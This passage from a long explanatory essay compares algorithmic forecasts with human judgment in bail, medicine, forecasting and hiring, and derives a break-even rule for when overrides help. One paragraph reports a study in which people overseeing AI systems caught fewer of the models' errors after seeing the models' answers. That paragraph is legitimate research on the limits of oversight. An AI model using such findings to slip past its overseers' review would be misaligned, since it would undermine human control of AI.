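Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by using the way New York assigns judges to cases, which depends on who is working in the courtroom at the time. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency. The assignment was therefore about as good as random, so lenient and strict judges could expect similar cases.

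Their data covered 758,027 defendants. They set 203,338 cases aside for a final test, used four-fifths of the rest to build the model, and reported results for the remaining 110,938. The model uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants by a short series of yes-or-no splits, and each new tree gives more weight to the cases that the earlier ones predicted worst. The model uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed court dates, to estimate the probability that the defendant would miss court if released. The paper calls this outcome "crime", although in the New York data it means only failing to appear.

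The model's predictions were fairly good by the usual standard. If one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't are picked at random, the model gives the first a higher risk about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But that score can't show whether a court would gain from using the model, because the gain also depends on how well judges already separate risky defendants from safe ones. Even a much better model would add nothing if judges already did this perfectly, and a much worse one would help if they released people at random.

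The judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of these released defendants missed court. This suggests that the judges were missing something, but they might have known the risk and released these people anyway because they were very reluctant to jail anyone. If so, a stricter judge should start by jailing the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases.

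Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by dividing judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the strictest released 22.3 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the defendants released by the most lenient group and simulated jailing them one by one, starting with those with the highest predicted risk, until the release rate matched that of a stricter group. Because all these defendants had actually been released, the researchers could count the missed court dates that remained and compare them with the stricter judges' actual record, without guessing what people in jail would have done.

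The table gives changes relative to the most lenient group.

| Stricter judges | Extra jailing | Fall in missed court dates | Fall with the same extra jailing in the model's order | Extra jailing needed for the judges' own fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient group | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter groups | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

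The second most lenient group of judges could have drawn all the extra defendants it jailed from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only a third came from that group. The rest had lower predicted risk, while riskier defendants went free. A high tolerance for risk cannot explain that pattern, because a tolerant judge would still want to jail the riskiest defendants first.

This method starts with people whom the lenient judges had already screened. If those judges were unusually good at spotting hidden dangers, some of the model's apparent success would be due to their skill. The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu warn that studies relying on which decision-maker was assigned each case can be highly misleading when they ignore differences in skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by building a model using only defendants released by lenient judges and applying it to people whom stricter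 judges had released. If the lenient judges had screened better, it would have predicted too few missed court dates in the stricter judges' cases, but its predictions were about right.

### What a court might gain

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation in which the court follows the model in every case. With the release rate unchanged, missed court dates fall by 24.7 per cent. With the number of missed court dates unchanged, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4 to about 15 per cent, a reduction given as 41.9 per cent in the final version of the study. The model also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases. Ordinary regression, an older method, improved on the judges too, and machine learning made the gains about a quarter larger.

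These figures depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so their behaviour had to be estimated from released defendants with similar records. Hidden tattoos would undermine those estimates. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record. In a more pessimistic version, they used the estimates at each level of risk only up to the share of defendants that the most lenient judges released, and assumed that everyone beyond that share would miss court. About 58 per cent of the reduction in missed court dates remained, or 44 per cent of the reduction in jailing. That would still mean about 14 per cent fewer missed dates or 18 per cent fewer people in jail.

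The simulation also assumes that judges never override the model. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that bad overrides would shrink the gains and good ones would increase them. The judges in the study already had a recommendation from an older six-item checklist to help them.

A second dataset gave smaller gains. It covered 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009, and counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. Following the model would have reduced failures by 18.8 per cent at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5 per cent at the same failure rate. The data didn't identify the judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues could not repeat their comparison of lenient and strict ones. The national result therefore relies entirely on estimates for people whom judges had jailed.

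### Goals that the model leaves out

A judge's decisions can lead to more missed court dates than a model's and still be better. This can happen when there are omitted payoffs, which are goals that the decision-maker properly pursues but the model's target leaves out. If judges accept a few more missed dates to keep violent people in jail, a comparison that counts only missed dates will treat their caution as error.

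Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because New York law gives judges a narrow aim. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges have several other aims. But judges don't always keep to the legal aim, so the researchers checked some other aims that New York's judges might have had.

Preventing violent crime was the most obvious other aim the judges might have had. The model had been trained only to predict missed court dates, but using it to release the same share of defendants as the judges did would also have cut new arrests by 11.1 per cent, arrests for violent crime by 15 per cent, and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent, because people likely to miss court were also likely to be arrested again. A version that predicted murder, rape and robbery directly would have cut arrests for those crimes by 57.3 per cent, from 1.4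 to 0.6 per cent of cases, and still done better than the judges on court attendance. An unstated aim of preventing violence therefore can't excuse the judges' record, at least if arrests are a fair measure of violence.

Race was another possible explanation for the model's advantage. The model had no information about race, but other facts can be correlated with it. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9 per cent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 per cent of those the model would have jailed, a small difference given the size of the test sample. The researchers then ranked each racial group separately and capped the number of Black and Hispanic defendants the model could jail at the judges' numbers. Almost all of the reduction in missed court dates remained. Tighter limits could lower the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population below the judges' figure and still reduce missed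 dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether judges had released risky people because the jails were full. They made the model match the city's release rate in each three-month period and found similar gains.

The data did not record jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues could not check whether some judges spare parents or workers from jail for reasons unrelated to court attendance. They cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia as indirect evidence that this matters little. Half of the 16 judges in the experiment, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already pursuing their own goals well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weak, because judges might have followed the official guidelines simply to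 make their decisions easier to defend.

### Whether any preferences could explain the choices

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) tests whether any preferences within a broad class could explain a judge's decisions, instead of checking possible goals one at a time. The bail study pooled the judges. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan argues that the study's conclusions require every judge to have the same preferences and equally good private information, and to treat a missed court date as equally bad whoever the defendant is. Rambachan tests each judge separately and drops those assumptions.

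The test supposes that a judge dislikes both needless detention and missed court dates, in any proportion. A judge who forecasts accurately will then release people whose risk is below some cut-off, t, and jail people whose risk is above it. The judge can use any private information in assessing that risk. The cut-off can differ between, say, young Black defendants and older white ones, so the test even allows for racial prejudice. But within one such group, t is the same for everybody. Now divide the group into bands of predicted risk. The average risk of the people whom the judge releases in any band can't be above t, and the average risk of those whom the judge jails in any band can't be below it, so

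rate among released, in any band ≤ t ≤ rate among jailed, in any band

A judge who breaks this rule has made a forecasting mistake that no cut-off can explain.

We can't observe how many jailed defendants would have missed court, but lenient judges' cases limit how high the number can be. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants in a low-risk band, and 9 of those miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court, the total would be at most 19. A stricter judge releases 70 out of 100 similar defendants, and 6 miss court. At most 13 of the 30 whom this judge jailed, or 43 per cent, would have missed court. If the same judge also releases defendants of the same race and age from a high-risk band, and half of them miss court, the judge has released people who were more likely to miss court than those jailed. Jailing some of the high-risk group in place of an equal number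 from the low-risk group would have meant fewer missed court dates with no more people in jail, however the judge weighs one against the other.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges who had heard the most cases, each with at least 5,000. When the cut-off could vary by race and age, five judges, or 20 per cent, failed. When it could vary by race and by whether the charge was a felony, 32 per cent failed. These figures correct for the chance that some judges will fail by bad luck when a researcher tests many of them. Without that correction, about half failed.

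Twenty per cent is a minimum, because a judge can forecast badly without breaking the rule clearly enough for the test to detect it. But the result depends on which facts the test allows to affect the cut-off. If every recorded fact can affect it, a different cut-off for each kind of defendant could explain any judge's decisions. The test also assumes that facts missing from the data don't affect the cut-off, so a judge who often released parents for their children's sake could fail it despite forecasting well.

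Where judges failed, their largest errors all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. Rambachan simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm for those defendants only. The results were never worse than the judges' own, and were up to 20 per cent better under some views of how bad needless detention is. Replacing the same judges for every defendant could make results up to 25 per cent worse. Both figures assume the least favourable behaviour from people whose outcomes are unknown, so the 25 per cent loss is only a possibility. But it is consistent with judges having useful private information about medium-risk defendants, even when they misjudge those at the extremes.

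### When untrained people matched a risk tool

The most prominent evidence that models don't predict better than people comes from Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guess whether each would be in trouble with the law again within two years. People were right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. Pooling people's answers raised their accuracy to 67 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

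That could mean that people are good at this task or that COMPAS is poor at it. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137, so the other facts seem to have added very little to its accuracy.

The experiment also made the task easier than a judge's. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2018) objects that participants saw almost only facts known to predict reoffending, and were told after each answer whether it was right. Real case files are full of irrelevant detail, and judges rarely find out whether a defendant reoffended. The rejoinder adds that even with these advantages, participants were less accurate than COMPAS by a statistically significant margin.

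In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) used 645 participants to test how much those conditions mattered. When they copied the original conditions, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. They then changed the outcome to arrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11 per cent of defendants. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. People were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it. They greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were.

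The gap between 60 and 89 per cent exaggerates the difference in skill, because someone who always predicted no arrest would also have been right 89 per cent of the time. People scored lower mainly because they predicted too many arrests, which is a kind of strictness.

Lin and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. They took offenders in a south-western state, 9 per cent of whom later went back to prison, and measured what share of those who went back were in the half that each method rated riskiest. A random half would include about 50 per cent of them. People who had read detailed descriptions and received no feedback found 58 per cent, a widely used risk tool called the LSI-R found 74 per cent, and the researchers' own regression found 80 per cent. Because each method selected the same share of offenders, these differences reflect skill at ranking. With only a few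 facts about each offender, people generally ranked them about as well as the models did. Ten more facts improved the regression's rankings but did little for people's.

Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism that feedback made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that the feedback stood in for the knowledge that judges and probation officers build up over years. But people learn to forecast from experience only if they find out how their cases turned out, and a judge never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Dressel also thinks that 65 or 70 per cent accuracy is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail for weeks, even if people are less accurate, and this objection is harder to answer.

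Neither experiment tested judges or let participants meet the defendants, so neither provides much evidence about the value of private information. They do show that a model can more easily outperform unaided people when outcomes are rare, the facts are numerous and nobody gets feedback, as is the case in most courts.

### Models that are badly built

A model can also do worse than people in a fair comparison. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that many of the tools in American criminal justice are no more accurate than the people they were meant to correct, or have no effect on outcomes. They cite a review that rated the predictive power of 19 prison and probation tools as moderate at best. Both economists worked on the New York bail study and remain optimistic about algorithms in general. They blame the failures on how the tools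 were built. Many developers ignore selective labels and omitted payoffs, or predict arrests for minor offences, which depend heavily on whom the police choose to stop.

New York's old six-item checklist had only modest accuracy. Among people arrested for felonies, 7 per cent of those it recommended for release missed court, compared with 16 per cent of those it did not. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast this with their own model, where the 1 per cent of people it rated riskiest missed court 56 per cent of the time. The comparison is unequal because the most extreme 1 per cent will look riskier than a broad category under almost any model. Still, the checklist's limited accuracy may explain why judges seemed to put only modest weight on its recommendations, as Kleinberg and colleagues report.

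Courts often buy such tools from outside companies and can't easily tell good ones from bad. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that American regulators require randomised trials before a new medicine goes on sale, and that in 2021 no similar rule applied to algorithms. A court that wants to know whether its tool forecasts better than its judges has to compare them itself, using its own cases.

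## Calculating when an override is worth making

In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation on learning that the professor had just broken a leg. Meehl advised overruling a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

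### What makes a broken leg different

A broken leg is easy to confirm, and it almost settles whether someone will go out that evening, because few people do so on the day they fracture a leg. It is missing from the equation only because it is rare. The sociologist may have studied hundreds of people without finding a single fracture, so the data could not show how a fracture affects going out. The sociologist can still predict the effect, because everybody knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get around.

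Most exceptions people claim lack at least one of these features. A judge who jails a defendant because of an old warrant is using a fact that New York's score already counts. A parole officer who senses a bad attitude can't confirm it and doesn't know how much it changes the odds. A manager may distrust applicants with gaps in their work history, but such gaps are common enough that the people who built the model could have tested whether they predict poor work, and may have found no link.

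Because broken legs are rare, a reviewer who often finds exceptions is probably mistaking other cases for them. Suppose a model is right in 90 per cent of 1,000 cases, and one of its errors involves a broken leg. A reviewer correctly overrides the model in that case, but also overrides it in 20 others on hunches that are no better than chance. The model was already right in about 18 of those 20, so the reviewer corrects about three errors, including the broken leg, and introduces about 18 new ones.

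### The break-even rule

Suppose that an override gains g points when the recommendation was wrong and loses l points when it was right, compared with following the recommendation. If p is the override precision, meaning the share of overrides in which the recommendation was in fact the worse choice, the average value of an override is

pg − (1 − p)l

which is positive only when

p > l/(g + l)

If a wrong override loses as much as a right one gains, more than half of the overrides have to be right for overriding to be worthwhile. If a wrong override loses three times as much, more than three-quarters have to be right.

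Only the overridden cases count here, not how accurate the reviewer would be if she decided every case alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of the rule for equal stakes. They assume that the model is more accurate than the person, and that the final decision follows both whenever they agree. The combination then outperforms both the model and the person if and only if more than half of the overrides are right, a condition they call "Human Correction". They also define a "broken leg" condition, which requires only that people sometimes catch one of the model's errors. Nearly any experienced reviewer will meet this second condition, so an anecdote about someone catching an error is weak evidence for discretion.

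The reviewer's time raises the bar, since checking a case takes time whether or not she ends up overriding. If each review costs c points and she overrides a share o of the cases, every override has to pay for 1/o reviews, and the rule becomes

p > (l + c/o)/(g + l)

Suppose g and l are both 1 point and each review subtracts 0.01 points. If she overrides 5 per cent of cases, more than 60 per cent of her overrides must be right for a net gain. If she overrides only 1 per cent, there is no net gain even if all her overrides are right.

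### What happens when the model improves

A hypothetical reviewer catches 60 per cent of a model's errors and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of its correct recommendations. The example assumes that the stakes are equal and her time is free. The figures below follow from the break-even rule, not from a published study.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct recommendations spoiled | Override precision | Accuracy after overrides |
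|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 87% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 88.5% |

The same reviewer improves the weakest model and makes the other two worse. A better model leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to spoil. If a is the model's accuracy, s the share of errors she catches and f the share of correct recommendations she overrides, she helps only when

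s(1 − a) > fa, or equivalently a < s/(s + f)

A decision-maker who catches 60 per cent of a model's errors but also overrides 10 per cent of its correct recommendations improves accuracy only if the model is right less than about 85.7 per cent of the time (0.6/0.7). To improve a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, she would have to override fewer than 3.2 per cent of its correct recommendations while still catching 60 per cent of its errors. If the model were perfect, her overrides would reduce accuracy to 90 per cent.

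Real clinicians can come very close to this reviewer. Campagner and colleagues gathered results from seven medical tasks in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The AI system was simulated in five tasks and real in the other two, which involved spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. The percentages below can be calculated from the paper's counts.

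| Task | Model right | Model's errors corrected | Correct answers overridden | Override precision | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 83% | 49% | 16% | 37% | 78% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 29% | 17% | 41% | 66% |
| Knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | 45% | 77% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 81% | 39% | 10% | 48% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 84% |
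| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | 69% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5% | 74% | 80% |

The clinicians who assessed ulcerative colitis corrected 63 per cent of the model's errors, overrode 10 per cent of its correct answers and raised accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. In the four tasks where fewer than half of the overrides were right, the final decisions were less accurate than the model's. In one of these, inflammation, 339 overrides were right and 360 were wrong, a difference so small that it could be due to chance.

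Overrides can lower accuracy even when the model is weak. The model for heart tracings was the least accurate of the seven, but the clinicians reading the tracings were right only 59 per cent of the time before they saw its answer. They caught too few of its errors to make up for the correct answers they rejected.

In Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians overrode the model about as often in the tasks where overrides did harm (16 to 29 per cent of decisions) as in the tasks where they helped (15 to 28 per cent), but they were right less often in the tasks where overrides did harm. Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but these counts don't show clinicians holding back.

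### Whether the reviewer's skill stays the same

The calculation for the invented reviewer assumes only two possible actions, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right action. With more options, she could replace one mistake with another. The calculation also assumes that she catches the same share of errors however good the model is. That is doubtful, because a better model may make subtler mistakes and people behave differently once they have seen a model's answer.

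Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. They combined people's answers by vote in groups of three. Without help, the groups correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, got wrong. When people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, that fell to 20.6 per cent. When Google's Gemini instead split each question into parts and suggested answers to some of them, people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

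People also agreed more often with the models' correct answers, by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, so both good and bad disagreements were less common with help. Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused all of these differences. But anyone who puts a reviewer's catch rate from working alone into the break-even formula is likely to overestimate what she will catch when she can see the model's answer. Giving her more time doesn't reliably help either, since people who took substantially longer were not consistently more accurate.

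Unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues call the first figure the opportunity and the second the risk. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the people's every time would have lost 2.8 points of accuracy, while choosing the right one every time would have gained 12.7. Their automatic methods for choosing between the two captured little of that gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and method, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the person and the model was better alone.

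Changing the model can also improve people's overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, divide the total loss from a set of decisions into the loss from following the recommendations and the loss that people add or avoid by responding to them. Changing the model can affect both parts. They tested this with an online game in which people hired imaginary applicants. Players knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76 per cent of decisions right.

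One algorithm gave the best advice for the whole pool of applicants. Another ignored the engineers, who players already knew were all good, and gave the best advice for everyone else. Players who used the second algorithm made better decisions than those who used the first, even though it could not have beaten the first if players had followed every recommendation. They also outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. They could override the algorithm when they knew better and rely on it when they were unsure. The game made this unusually easy, because players could see a chart of exactly how job and personality determined an applicant's quality.

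### Putting the stakes into the cut-off

The two kinds of error are seldom equally bad. When patients arrive at an emergency department with bleeding in the gut, sending home someone who needs urgent treatment is much worse than admitting someone who doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' decisions about 3,617 such patients at three American hospitals with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts about a patient to give a number from 0 to 23. About 42 per cent of cases counted as serious, meaning that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, or died or had to be readmitted within 30 days.

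| Who is admitted | Patients admitted | Serious cases admitted | Other cases sent home | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Admitting only patients who score above 7 gives the highest number of correct decisions, but it sends home 27 per cent of the serious cases. Medical guidelines classify only patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. Doctors who follow them admit many patients needlessly in order to avoid a few disasters.

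Suppose that missing a serious case is nine times as bad as a needless admission. If the recommendation is to send a patient home, a right override gains 9 points and a wrong one loses 1, so overriding is worthwhile when more than 10 per cent of such overrides are right. If the recommendation is to admit, a right override gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so more than 90 per cent must be right. A single precision figure for all of a hospital's overrides therefore doesn't show whether each kind is worthwhile.

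These stakes are the same for nearly every patient, so the hospital can account for them once, by recommending admission whenever the predicted risk is above 10 per cent. If it instead recommends admission only above 50 per cent and relies on doctors to admit the patients in between, the doctors will at best reproduce the lower cut-off. In practice they will apply it less consistently and spend time doing so.

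Once the cut-off includes the stakes, a doctor who overrides because a missed bleed would be terrible counts those stakes twice. Suppose the recommendation is to send home 100 patients, each with a predicted risk of 4 per cent. If the forecast is accurate, admitting them all saves four serious cases, worth 36 points, but causes 96 needless admissions at a loss of one point each, for a net loss of 60 points. A New York judge who sets bail only because a felony charge is violent makes the same mistake, since the recommendation already takes the charge into account.

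An override can be justified when the stakes are unusual for one patient. If a patient lives alone, two hours from the nearest hospital, a missed bleed might be 30 times as bad as a needless admission. The right cut-off for that patient is then 1/31, or about 3.2 per cent, so a doctor can accept a forecast of 4 per cent risk and still be right to override the usual cut-off and admit the patient. If many patients live that far away, though, the hospital should record the distance and adjust the cut-off for all of them.

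### Adjusting a numerical forecast

Many overrides change a number instead of reversing a yes-or-no recommendation. For example, a warehouse planner might raise a sales forecast after a customer calls. The planner has to decide whether to change the forecast and by how much.

Let e be the amount by which the model's forecast will fall short of the true figure. It averages zero and has variance V. The planner's private signal suggests a correction of e + n, where n is unrelated noise with variance N. If the planner moves the forecast by a fraction w of the suggested correction, the remaining error is (1 − w)e − wn, and the average squared error is

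(1 − w)²V + w²N

The squared error of the adjusted forecast is smallest when w equals the best weight, V/(V + N). It is below V, the squared error of the unadjusted forecast, only when w is between zero and twice the best weight. A planner who moves the forecast in a sensible direction can therefore still make it worse by moving it too far.

Suppose that V is 1 and N is 4. The best weight is 0.2.

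| Weight on the signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4 |

Suppose the model is typically wrong by 100 boxes and the planner's signal by 200, and a call suggests that sales will be 300 boxes above the forecast. The best response is to add 60 boxes, and adding 120 is no better on average than ignoring the call. A planner who regularly adds the full amount will quadruple the squared error and double the typical error from 100 boxes to 200, while using the calls perfectly would reduce the typical error only to about 89. The planner has real information in all of these cases, but people who are overconfident in their private signals can easily adjust the forecast so much that they make it worse.

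Better models cause the same problem here as they did for the reviewer. If a new model halves the typical error to 50 boxes, V falls to 0.25 and the best weight falls to about 0.06. A planner who keeps using the old best weight of 0.2 now raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.32.

This calculation assumes that the planner's noise is unrelated to the model's error, that squared error is a fair measure of the harm, and that the signal isn't biased. If customers exaggerate their orders to make sure they get stock, the planner should first subtract the usual exaggeration.

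### Testing whether people add information

In the emergency departments, doctors did about as well as the score at a similar level of strictness. They admitted 86 per cent of patients and their accuracy was 55 per cent, both between the figures for the score's two lowest cut-offs. This may be because the doctors knew nothing that the score left out, or because they had useful private information but lost its value through noise.

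Alur and colleagues devised a test that can tell these apart. It pairs patients who match on all nine facts in the score, then tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the decisions reflect only the nine facts and noise, swapping them won't make the results better or worse on average. The researchers repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the doctors must have been using something beyond the nine facts that predicts the outcome.

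Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the two patients' decisions would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. It would have changed nothing in the other 956, where both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than once in 1,000 tries. The test is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but that information made a visible difference in only a few pairs.

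Some of the doctors' extra information could also go into a better model. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which doctors can find out by asking. The outcome measure may also make the doctors' decisions look better than they were, because an admitted patient might have an urgent procedure but would have recovered without it if sent home. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because specialists, not the emergency doctors, decided on those procedures and because the study's data included readmissions.

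Exact matches are hard to find when a model uses hundreds of facts or a whole image. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group cases that a whole class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, can barely distinguish. Within each group, every such model's forecasts are almost unrelated to the outcome. If a person's forecasts are still related to the outcome, the person is adding something that no model in the class can.

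They prove that a simple formula can then use the person's forecast, Ŷ, to predict the outcome, Y, better than any model in the class. Within a group, its average squared error is lower by at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)², minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Suppose that half the patients in a group have a disease, and a doctor judges half the group to be ill and is right about 70 per cent of the patients. The models can do no better than give everyone a 50 per cent chance, for a squared error of 0.25. A formula that gives a 70 per cent chance to the patients the doctor judged ill and 30 per cent to the rest has a squared error of 0.21. The covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed reduction is 4 × 0.1², or 0.04, which equals the improvement here. The weight given to the doctor's opinion is estimated from past cases, and is zero if the opinion is unrelated to the outcome, so the doctor doesn't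 have to judge her own reliability.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Three radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But for 148 patients, or 29.6 per cent, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, and the radiologists could partly tell which of those predictions were wrong. Among these patients, the first radiologist also diagnosed a collapse in 84.0 per cent of those who had one and 57.1 per cent of those who did not.

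That is real information, but it would have been a poor basis for overrides. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. If each radiologist had overruled the algorithms every time the two disagreed, the results would have been as follows.

| Radiologist | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | 51% |
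| Second | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| Third | 8 | 7 | 53% |

If a missed collapse and a false alarm were equally bad, two of the three would have done about as much good as harm. If a missed collapse is appreciably worse, all three would have done more harm than good. A formula could still have used what the radiologists saw by treating their disagreement as a reason to lower the predicted risk. They had only the X-ray, so they had noticed something in it that these eight algorithms did not detect, and a newer model might detect it too.

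Even when a formula sets the weight given to doctors' decisions, the gain can be small, as it was in the emergency departments. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups, each made up of patients whom a class of small decision trees could not tell apart. Doctors' decisions still helped to predict who was seriously ill within groups. But adding them to the forecast reduced the squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 724 patients.

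A hospital can also use the groups to decide where to allow overrides. One policy that Alur and colleagues examined lets doctors decide in the single group where their opinion added most, and makes the same decision for everyone in each of the other six, which automates 86 per cent of decisions. Admissions fall from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent of non-serious cases, and from 99.7 to 97.4 per cent of serious ones. Because 42 per cent of cases are serious, the policy avoids about 14 needless admissions for each extra serious case it sends home. By the break-even rule, it is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than 14 times as bad as a needless admission. It would not meet guidelines that call for catching at least 99 per cent of serious cases. The true trade-off may be worse, because the researchers compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, and some of those policies will have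 looked good by luck.

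## Measuring what overrides do in courts, hiring and inspections

Applying the break-even rule requires knowing how often overrides are right, but selective labels often make this hard to measure. Researchers have found ways around this problem in four real workplaces where staff saw a recommendation and could override it. None of the models involved was a modern AI system.

### Hiring managers and a job test

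*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; final version 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. A testing company gave applicants an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and used the answers to rate 48 per cent of them green (the best rating), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from some 400,000 applicants.

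The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so short stays were expensive. The colours helped to predict length of stay. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter, even though managers could ignore it.

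Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. The raw count depends on the applicants as well as the manager, since nobody can make an exception when every applicant is green. They therefore divided it by the largest count possible with the same applicants and the same number of jobs:

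Exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens + yellows not hired)] / largest possible count

Suppose a manager has five jobs and 20 applicants, of whom 10 are green, 6 yellow and 4 red. She hires three greens, one yellow and one red. She has chosen the yellow over the seven remaining greens, and the red over those seven greens and the five remaining yellows, which makes 19 exceptions. She could have made at most 70, by hiring all four reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is 19/70, or 27 per cent. The average in the study was 22 per cent.

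A high rate could be a good or a bad sign. In the theory that Hoffman and colleagues use to interpret it, a manager values an applicant at

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's worth to the firm and b is anything else that sways the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. The weight k measures the manager's bias. The manager can't observe a directly, but gets a noisy signal of it from the interview and CV. Managers make more exceptions when their signal is more precise, which improves their hires, and also when k is larger, which makes their hires worse. If managers differed only in how much they knew, those who made the most exceptions would have the best hires. If those managers instead have the worst hires, bias or error must explain at least some of the exceptions.

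Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires. New workers stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above average. Both figures compare managers at the same location, and the 6 per cent figure also adjusts for the number of applicants and their colour ratings. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that a firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15 per cent longer than one whose managers were at the 90th.

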